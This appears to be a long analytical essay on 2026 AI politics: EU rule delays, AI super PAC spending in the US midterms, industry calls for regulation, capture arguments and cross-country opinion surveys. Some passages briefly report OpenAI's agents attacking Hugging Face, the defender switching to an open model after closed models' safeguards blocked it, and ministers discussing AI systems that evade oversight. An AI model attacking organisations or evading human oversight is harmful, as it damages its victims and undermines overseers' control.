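Business won a clearer victory with the Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that it took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of those duties had been due to start on 2 August. The high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so the delay helped a wide range of European businesses that build or use these systems.

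The EU did not postpone its powers over general-purpose models. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Most companies that build frontier models are American.

An explanation based on industrial interests would predict this combination, because Europe delayed the rules that affected many of its own businesses and kept the ones that fell mainly on foreign companies. But someone who worried mostly about catastrophe might have made the same choice, since a biased hiring system won't cause one. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. And the Omnibus tightened the law in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude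 images.

### The money in the American midterms

American companies and investors spent money on both sides of the argument over AI regulation in 2026. The largest network opposed to strict rules, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants a single national standard that would override stricter state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

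The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The company gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million more to its super PACs, based on the donations listed in Citation Needed's *Public First*.

Sledge (2026) points out in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not go towards elections. This restriction matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. It doesn't have to name those donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of what the nonprofit passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors other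 than Anthropic. Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

By Gage's count, groups that favour more safeguards or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, while Leading the Future and its arms spent $27.9 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts that network's spending higher, at $37.6 million.

Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a Democrat who co-wrote New York State's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

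The network did no better in November. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Since Democrats were winning across the country, neither network's record is strong evidence of how voters judged its policies.

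The advertisements were often about something other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs appealed to voters' existing loyalties instead of trying to change their views on AI. A winning candidate could therefore owe the industry a favour even though voters had not chosen its policies.

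The Campaign Legal Center thinks corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Losing an election doesn't entirely disprove this, because campaign money can also frighten other politicians or buy access to members of Congress in safe seats, where Leading the Future did most of its general-election spending. But the industry had also failed to get its main demand from Congress. Republicans had tried and failed several times to override state AI laws, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who works on AI policy.

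Business groups have a reasonable argument for a national standard, since complying with dozens of different laws is expensive. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's Paris speech and warned that fragmented state rules could make the United States fall behind its competitors. Opponents reply that Congress might override the state laws without replacing them, so much of the dispute is about what a federal law would contain. Brad Carson of Public First, for example, would accept a national standard if it dealt with the problems comprehensively.

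### When companies ask for rules

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. He also warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom". Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

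Amodei and Altman presented their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg thought this statement undercut the industry's usual claim that it can't escape the race.

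Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council a different warning, that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI. He based this on an attack on his company by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open model from China instead. His example shows that a safeguard can stop a defender as well as an attacker. But an open model can help attackers too, and its developer can't take it back once people have downloaded it.

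In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation for frontier developers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

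All of these people have a business interest that could explain what they said:

| Person | Position in autumn 2026 | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Slow down and pass binding rules | A leading company can afford to comply |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Share incident reports between countries | The same |
| Huang (Nvidia) | The fears are overblown | Faster development needs more chips |
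| Delangue (Hugging Face) | Concentrated control is the bigger danger | His platform distributes open models |

The table is less informative than it looks, because if Altman had opposed all regulation, we could have explained that just as easily by saying that rules cost OpenAI money. OpenAI's president was funding a network against strict rules while Altman was asking the Security Council for shared ones. Someone could consistently want both a light national law and an international alert system, but OpenAI's interest evidently doesn't determine what its leaders will support.

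### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had been making related arguments since September. As *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) put it, companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he also suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted much of the debate, was "orchestrated".

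The usual answer to Sacks's point about permission comes from the race model, in which a company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival win. Competing companies may also break competition law if they agree to slow down. Still, if OpenAI has slowed before and remained among the leaders, companies can do more voluntarily than they sometimes suggest.

Critics other than Trump's allies also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, writing for the left-wing New Republic, thinks AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but denies that this is a reason to let the industry police itself.

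Under Amodei's plan, outside testers could contradict a company, and the government could stop it from training a model. A stronger objection is that Anthropic would still influence the details, such as which models count as risky. A high threshold would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but it could also discourage them from building models powerful enough to cross it, which would benefit the companies already above it.

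Sacks has a financial interest too, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence. Its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that he has extensive investments in AI. Whether outside testing would prevent a catastrophe doesn't depend on who proposed it, and if a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, we would have to dismiss both Amodei's case for rules and Sacks's case against them.

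### Separating interest from belief

People's beliefs can match their business interests because the beliefs influenced which business they chose. People who think AI is mostly safe are more likely to invest in many AI start-ups, and people who worry about it may found a company that advertises its caution. Andreessen and Amodei could therefore both sincerely hold positions that suit their businesses.

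A company's support for a rule is good evidence of sincere concern only if an insincere company would be unlikely to support it. Suppose we start out thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A sincere one would support a certain rule 80% of the time, and an insincere one 60% of the time, because the rule also hurts its competitors. Learning that the company supports the rule raises the probability that it is sincere only to:

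0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

If the rule would be so costly that an insincere company would support it only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%.

Most of what Altman asked for at the Security Council is closer to the first case, since reporting incidents costs a large company little. Amodei's request for government power to block training is closer to the second. The Trump administration had forced two Anthropic models offline that June, and in September Trump had singled out Amodei while boasting of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. A company that cared only about profit would probably not want such a government to have more control over it, although Amodei may have expected a friendlier one by the time the law took effect. The proposed delay is harder to judge, because it would postpone Anthropic's revenue but would also preserve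 its lead over American competitors if they had to wait just as long.

Amodei says that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so his belief in them did not come from owning part of the company. But Anthropic has also supported policies that benefit it, such as export controls on chips, which Amodei lists among the measures it has backed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Those controls may buy time for safety, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

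The 2023 dispute provides less evidence of what the companies believed. Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed rules that would have cost them money, which we would expect whether or not they thought their models were dangerous. To learn what they believed, we would need to know whether they took costly precautions that no law required, or whether they had argued against such rules before they had products to sell.

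### Do countries without AI companies want stricter rules?

If governments mainly protect their own companies, governments without leading AI developers should favor strict rules most. The September 2026 call for mandatory testing fits this prediction fairly well, since most of its signatories have no frontier developer, and the United States, China and France did not sign.

But only 20 countries signed at first, about a tenth of the UN's members. Most of the others have no frontier developer either, so having no company to protect is not enough to make a government demand strict rules. Some governments probably never considered the text, and others wanted to avoid annoying Washington or Beijing. Many also have interests that strict rules could harm.

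Countries that can't build frontier models still want to use them. If testing delays a release or makes companies sell only to approved partners, poorer countries may be the last to get access. Rules that discourage developers from publishing open models would take away a cheap alternative that no foreign company can switch off. Losing access is a realistic fear, because the export controls of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's users around the world within a day or so.

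Export controls on chips make governments even more suspicious. Pakistan's complaint to the Security Council about safety measures was partly about the American controls. Some of the same people call for both safety rules and chip controls, so these governments can easily conclude that the rules are another way to keep them behind. They might accept testing more readily if it came with guaranteed access to the models that passed.

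The prediction therefore needs to account for what a country buys as well as what it makes. Norway and Pakistan both lack a leading AI company, but Norway is rich and allied with the United States, so it can be fairly confident of getting access to American models. Norway called for mandatory testing, while Pakistan warned about how safety rules could be misused. The two countries also have very different moral traditions, so this comparison can't rule out a cultural explanation. Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the call alongside Norway, which makes a cultural explanation less convincing but also counts against the idea that poorer countries will put access first.

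## Whether publics differ as their governments do

If moral traditions drive national positions, they should influence ordinary people at least as much as ministers, who also have allies and companies to consider. The countries with the most worried people should then have the most worried governments. Public opinion should also stay roughly steady when a new government takes office, since the voters' traditions haven't changed. Neither prediction fits the surveys of 2025 and 2026 well, although few pollsters have asked about catastrophe.

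### Which publics worry most

In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. They could answer that they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report the results from 28,333 adults outside the United States and about 5,000 Americans. In three of the countries, people answered as follows:

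| | United States | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 50% | 39% | 19% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 46% | 39% |
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 47% | 41% | 14% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 44% | 57% | 89% |

Americans and Italians were the most worried of the 25 publics, even though the American government had just made AI dominance its aim. Only 29% of Germans and 31% of Swedes were more concerned than excited about AI, although both countries are subject to the EU's AI Act, which is much stricter than any American federal law. The first prediction therefore fails for the United States, the country that matters most.

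It fits India better, where few people were mainly worried and the government hosted a summit whose declaration does not contain the word "risk". But only 74% of Indian respondents chose one of the three answers in the table. Unfamiliarity with AI, rather than a more relaxed attitude to it, probably explains some of the difference between India and the United States.

Americans might also be worried because their government is not. People who think nobody is protecting them have more reason to worry, and Pew found that in most countries people who were excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. If this explanation is right, public opinion is partly a reaction to policy, and we would expect publics to be more worried where governments are less worried.

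Tradition explains how worried publics are better than it explains governments' positions. After the United States and Italy, the most worried countries were Australia, Brazil, Greece and Canada, all of them historically Christian, while South Korea and India were the least worried. This roughly fits Younas's account of the traditions, although Germans and Swedes were much closer to the Japanese (28%) than to the Italians. Even if tradition did explain how worried people are, it would explain national positions only if governments followed their publics.

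The English-speaking countries show how loosely public attitudes and government positions are linked. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its 2026 AI Monitor, and its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI than most. In Britain, 62% said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with a survey average of 50%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. A shared language and shared media might explain the resemblance just as well as shared values. Yet the four governments acted differently in autumn 2026, when Australia signed the call for mandatory testing and Canada signed Macron's Paris Call, while neither Britain nor the United States was among the first signatories of either.

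Pew did not survey China, but in Ipsos surveys the share of Chinese respondents who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 9 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain, so Chinese opinion moved in the same direction as Western European opinion and by a similar amount. In both China and India, more than 80% of employees said they used AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide (Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*). People who use a technology every day may find it less frightening, whatever their cultural traditions.

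### Support for rules

Most people want AI regulated, at least in principle. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 70% thought regulation was necessary and 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Only 43% considered existing rules adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

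These answers do not show which rules people want, since someone worried about fake videos and someone worried about escaped AI agents would both say that regulation is necessary. Trusting a country to regulate AI is also different from wanting it to do so. The 89% of Indians who trust their country to regulate AI might be happy for it to do very little.

American voters seem to differ considerably from their government on international rules for AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. Only about 26% of the voters chose technology companies, while more than half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs, an approach Kratsios rejected in New Delhi two years later. The survey was small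 and predates Trump's return to office, so some Republicans may since have adopted his view.

### General worry and belief in catastrophe

Pew asked about AI in daily life and Ipsos asked about products and services, so neither question directly measured concern about catastrophic risk. A person could be "more concerned than excited" because they hate customer-service chatbots, without having thought about human extinction, and someone who enjoys using AI every day could still expect it to cause a catastrophe.

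The few polls on catastrophe suggest that many people believe in the danger but give it a low priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters surveyed, did not name AI.

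Perhaps these voters did not mean what they said, or thought the danger too distant to affect their vote. The number who call AI a priority also depends on the question. The British research firm Public First (unrelated to the American campaign network of the same name) polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration. People are more likely to include an issue in a list of future worries than to name it as one of the two that matter most today.

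The way pollsters ask their questions can also influence how many people say they expect a catastrophe. In one poll, YouGov listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that it was impossible, so that the questions would not imply that AI was a threat. It also helps to ask about likelihood and severity separately, because a single question about "concern" would mix the two judgements. The voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging if they happened.

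All of these results on extinction come from the United States, so they cannot show whether Chinese or Indian people believe in catastrophe more or less than Americans do. The best evidence on worry does compare many countries.

### Different people or different reasoning

Two publics can give different answers for two reasons. A difference is compositional if the countries contain different shares of the same kinds of people, and structural if the same attitudes lead to different conclusions in each country. In this invented example, everyone is either an optimist or a pessimist about AI, and the question is whether they support its use by the military:

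| | Optimists in the population | Support among optimists | Support among pessimists | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Country B | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Country C | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |

Country B supports military AI less than Country A does only because it has fewer optimists, so the difference is compositional. Country C has as many optimists as Country A, but both its optimists and its pessimists are less willing to support military AI, which is a structural difference. If Chinese and American people reasoned about AI in fundamentally different ways, we would expect structural differences. A compositional difference could still be cultural, because a tradition might produce more optimists, but it would mean that the two publics could understand each other's arguments.

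Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested for both kinds of difference. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

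Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the other 95% was between people in the same country. When the researchers accounted for individual attitudes, such as whether people thought AI was beneficial and how willing they were to use military force, the variation between countries fell by 48%. So about half of the small difference between countries arose because these attitudes were more common in some countries than in others. The rest could come from differences between the countries themselves or from attitudes the researchers didn't measure.

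The 5% figure slightly understates how much the countries differ. Individual survey answers are noisy, and that noise counts as variation within countries, whereas a government cares mainly about the average. By the researchers' estimate of the variance, a typical country's average was about 0.3 points from the overall average on the seven-point scale. That difference is modest, but it could turn a narrow majority into a minority.

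The structural differences in support for military AI followed alliances and threats more than moral traditions. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. In Britain and the United States, support was higher among people who trusted the United States. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including Taiwan and the United States, which counts against the view that fear of China drives the American public's enthusiasm for AI.

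Support was highest overall in China and Taiwan, which share a Confucian heritage but are political opponents with very different systems of government. This is some of the best survey evidence for a cultural explanation. However, the two might also go to war with each other, which could make both publics keener on new weapons. Jungherr and colleagues' tests also suggested that people in different countries used the combined six-item scale somewhat differently, so comparing its averages across countries is less reliable than comparing what predicts support.

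Publics agreed most clearly on human control. The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in every country, and in Britain its average rating was just below the middle of the scale. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI accurately, Trump and Xi agreed on something that both their publics already favoured.

### Germany and China

A much smaller comparison, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), found signs of both compositional and structural difference. In it, 52 people from Germany and 60 from China rated possible developments in AI over the next decade. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the Chinese participants rated the developments at about +20% overall and the Germans at about −12%. The Chinese participants also saw less risk and more benefit.

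The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. In a statistical model of their overall ratings, the Chinese gave the two almost equal weight (−0.46 for risk and +0.48 for benefit), while the Germans gave much more weight to benefit (+0.72) than to risk (−0.34). Since risk counted for less in the Germans' judgements than in those of the Chinese, their more negative view of AI probably had more to do with how little benefit they expected.

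This is weak evidence about the Chinese public. The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and one Chinese graduate student sent the survey to friends, colleagues and family. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so a typical development had about a dozen ratings from each country. The Chinese group also had more women and more people with advanced degrees.

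Even a reliable difference might not come from tradition. Brauner and colleagues note that China's government-controlled media tend to present AI favourably, while German media are more cautious. If official coverage makes people optimistic, politics is influencing opinion, which is the reverse of the cultural explanation. They also describe an earlier study in which Chinese participants were more accepting of AI than Germans but did not clearly differ in how much they feared it. Another study, covering 20 countries, found that age, gender and education explained attitudes to AI better than national culture did.

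### Opinion when governments change

American concern did not fall when the government became less cautious. In 2021, Biden's first year in office, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 50% in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and 52% a year later, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). This counts against the idea that voters simply copy the president. But concern rose 15 points in five years, and we would expect it to be steadier if it came from a moral tradition. New AI products are a more likely cause of the rise.

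Republican and Democratic voters have also converged, at least in their general worry about AI, even as American AI policy has become more partisan. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reposted Pew analysis, puts the shares at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in June 2025. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. Biden was president for most of that time, so the change fits a pattern in which people worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of it.

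Trust in governments to regulate AI is more partisan than worry about AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. That 18-point gap is wider than the 13-point gap between Americans' and Britons' trust in their own countries. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries they surveyed. Trust in foreign regulators also varies with people's politics. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, but only 15% of those on the left did.

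By June 2026, 67% of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI and nearly two-thirds thought it was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The 67% who distrusted the government must include many Republicans.

Opinion can also change quickly while the government stays the same. In India, the share of people nervous about AI rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed. Attitudes to AI, unlike moral traditions, can evidently change as fast as government policy.

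### News coverage by country and by party

News coverage could help create these attitudes, and it differs by both country and political leaning. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers also compared American outlets rated left-wing with those rated right-wing:

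| Share of articles covering | Lowest and highest country | American left-wing outlets | American right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 31.1% (United States) to 38.6% (Australia) | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 15.5% (India) to 25.9% (Israel) | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 25.1% (Israel) to 44.6% (South Africa) | 36.7% | 25.7% |

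The gap between left and right in the United States was about as wide as the widest gap between countries for misuse and discrimination, but countries differed more for social and economic harm.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets also sometimes meant opposite things by the same kind of risk. Right-wing outlets covered the danger that the government would misuse AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-wing outlets worried that AI would amplify extremists. On the safety of AI systems, left-wing outlets focused on weak safeguards and right-wing outlets on extinction and loss of control. Readers of right-wing news were therefore hearing about loss of control shortly before a Republican administration removed it from official policy.

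The researchers could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, and right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American sample. They gave examples of coverage of extinction but did not count how often such coverage appeared.

### What people disagree about when they disagree

A clash of moral traditions should appear in arguments as a clash of values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such clashes in almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview series popular with AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones. They then used the models to pair optimists with pessimists and identify the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled everything else.

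On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, such as whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could restrain a dangerous one. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes.

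Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the method could miss some conflicts over values. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models also recovered unstated premises, and that disagreements about values were much more common when guests discussed AI companions. The guests are mostly experts on a single podcast, so they are not a sample of any public, and certainly not of the Chinese public. Values may also influence which forecasts people believe, as theories of cultural cognition propose. But if most of the argument is about what AI will do, new evidence could narrow the disagreement, which fits how several governments responded to the events of summer 2026.

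### Whether publics are closer together than governments

Comparing publics across countries is difficult even when the samples are large. Words such as "concerned" and "nervous" may sound stronger in one language than in another, and Jungherr and colleagues translated their questions from a German original. Online surveys miss people who rarely use the internet. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more excited about AI, so online surveys probably make publics look too optimistic, especially in poorer countries. In China, people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, which would exaggerate the difference between Chinese and Western opinion.

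With those limits, publics seem closer together than governments on what they want. Support for regulation is widespread, and people in all nine countries of the military study were most reluctant to let machines kill without human control. Their governments are much further apart on binding rules and international institutions. Publics vary in how much they worry, with the share who are mainly concerned ranging from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States. But these differences do not match those between governments, although a cultural explanation requires them to.

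Governments can ignore their publics on AI partly because so few people base their vote on it. A president who rejects global rules has little to fear from voters who want them if only 6% consider AI a top issue, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections. Foreign policy gives leaders even more freedom, because most people never find out what their diplomats agreed to or refused. Burnham may be an exception, since he mentioned public worry when he began seeking an international agreement. If more voters make AI a priority, public opinion could influence national positions much more than it has.

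## Whether political explanations hide cultural differences

Surveys about AI can't rule out every cultural explanation, because culture could affect national positions without changing people's opinions of AI. It might influence which parties a country has, which foreign states its leaders fear and how much freedom they think companies should have. If so, a political explanation would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out the cultural causes of the politics.

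### How politics can hide a cultural cause

Suppose Country A has an old tradition of suspicion towards the state and Country B does not. Because of this tradition, Country A has a government that dismisses catastrophic AI risk 60% of the time, and Country B only 40% of the time. In both countries, a dismissive government scores 2 out of 10 for how seriously it takes the risk, and a worried one scores 7. Their long-run averages are:

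Country A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4

Country B: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5

Tradition causes the entire one-point difference. But a researcher who compared the countries only when they had similar governments would find no difference, and could wrongly conclude that tradition had no effect. Any test that controls for interests and alliances before looking for an effect of culture has this flaw if culture helped create them. It could make the strong thesis, that moral tradition explains little, look true when it is false.

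The weak thesis is easier to defend. In the example, a change of government moves a country's score by five points, while tradition moves the average by one. A cause also isn't more important just because it comes earlier. Traditions have earlier causes of their own, including wars and rulers, and many of those were political.

The objection is useful only if its proponents can explain how culture affects policy and make a prediction that we can check. Scholars have proposed at least four ways this could happen.

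### Worldviews within a country

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people notice dangers that discredit behaviour they already dislike, and overlook those that would discredit their own way of life. The law professor Dan Kahan explains their main example, the environment, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. People who value free competition tend to dismiss warnings about pollution, because accepting them would lead to restrictions on industry. People who see industry as a source of inequality find the same warnings easy to believe.

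Kahan and his colleagues tested the theory by placing Americans on two scales, one from hierarchy (the view that rank and role should decide who does what) to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism. In one experiment, participants judged whether a scientist was a trustworthy expert. The Journalist's Resource reports that 88% of egalitarian communitarians trusted a scientist who said global warming was a high risk, while 86% of hierarchical individualists trusted one who said the risk was low. When a scientist said that concealed guns were very dangerous, 80% of egalitarian communitarians trusted him, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists.

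Applied to AI, the theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will dismiss loss of control, since the obvious remedies restrict business, and will distrust the scientists who warn about it. Surveys so far have instead found Republicans and Democrats about equally worried about AI. But party is only a rough substitute for worldview. Kahan's two scales are independent, so they sort people into four groups (Cultural Cognition Project, 2011), and one party can contain members of several.

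*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It sorts 5,255 Americans from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI risk, then compares the groups' views on road safety. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious it thought driving hazards were. The study treats this as evidence for Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, but a general tendency to worry would produce the same pattern. The theory predicts that people worry selectively, like Kahan's example of a cowboy who dismisses global warming but fears that social deviance will bring disaster.

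Kahan has a good explanation for why the parties are not divided over AI risk. A danger divides people along cultural lines only when it stands for something they are already fighting about. That depends on a country's history, so hierarchical people in England and America may view guns differently. AI may not have acquired such a meaning yet. Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" to control AI could give it one, in which case we would expect Republican voters to become less worried than Democrats over the next few years. If that happens, though, a politician will have triggered the cultural division.

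Kahan's scales also come close to measuring the attitudes they are meant to explain. One item is the statement that government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". It would be unsurprising if people who agreed with it also opposed regulating AI. A link between their answers and a factual belief, such as whether an AI agent could escape from a test, would be more informative.

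Cultural cognition could explain the American reversal of 2025, but that explanation requires dropping the idea of a single national tradition. Kahan's questions may also not work abroad. Douglas thought they had an American feel, and Kahan suspects they would work poorly if simply translated into Swedish or Portuguese.

Another cultural theorist, Steve Rayner, thought that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people hold them only while they work there. On this view, an official who moved from an AI company to an intelligence agency would soon start worrying about spies. Kahan doubts this, but notes that nobody seems to have tested it by moving people between institutions at random. If Rayner was right, policies should partly persist after an election if the same agencies remain, which might help explain why CAISI's testing for weapons risks continued under Trump.

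### National visions of technology

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and politics affect each other, looked for differences between whole countries. They introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared vision of the future that a nation hopes to reach through technology. NEA (2019), a presentation for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, quotes a later definition that requires such a vision to be "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed", so a minister's personal enthusiasm would not be enough.

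Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could run away if nobody contained it. South Korea's vision was "atoms for development". The two countries therefore responded very differently to the same shocks, such as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The NEA presentation adds Germany:

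| | United States | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Runaway accidents | Dependence on others for energy | Irresponsible and catastrophic damage |
| What is at stake | Control of the technology | Control of the nation's future | Control of state power |
| Policy focus | Controlling radiation | Building national capacity | Increasing transparency |

If these visions carry over to AI, Americans should want to contain it and South Koreans should want to build it. Pew's survey results fit this well, since Americans were among the most worried and South Koreans the least. The German results fit less well, because Germans were much less worried than Americans.

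Government positions on AI fit these national visions less well. Since 2025 the American government has talked about AI much as South Korea once talked about the atom, as a way to build national strength. South Korea, meanwhile, co-hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers discussed AI systems that evade human oversight. Germany, whose nuclear debate was about irresponsible risk, opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023. Biden's order could be read as expressing the American vision of containment and Trump's as expressing a rival one, but if each government can choose its own vision, the choice is political.

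Political conditions might also explain the original nuclear case. Sovacool identifies six factors that helped nuclear power to grow in Japan and South Korea, including strong state guidance of the economy, centralised energy planning and weak civic activism. South Korea began building reactors under an authoritarian president, who had less to fear from protesters than an American governor did. However, two of the other factors are officials' faith in technical expertise and campaigns that linked technology with national revival. Jasanoff and Kim would probably count both as parts of an imaginary, so the political and cultural explanations overlap.

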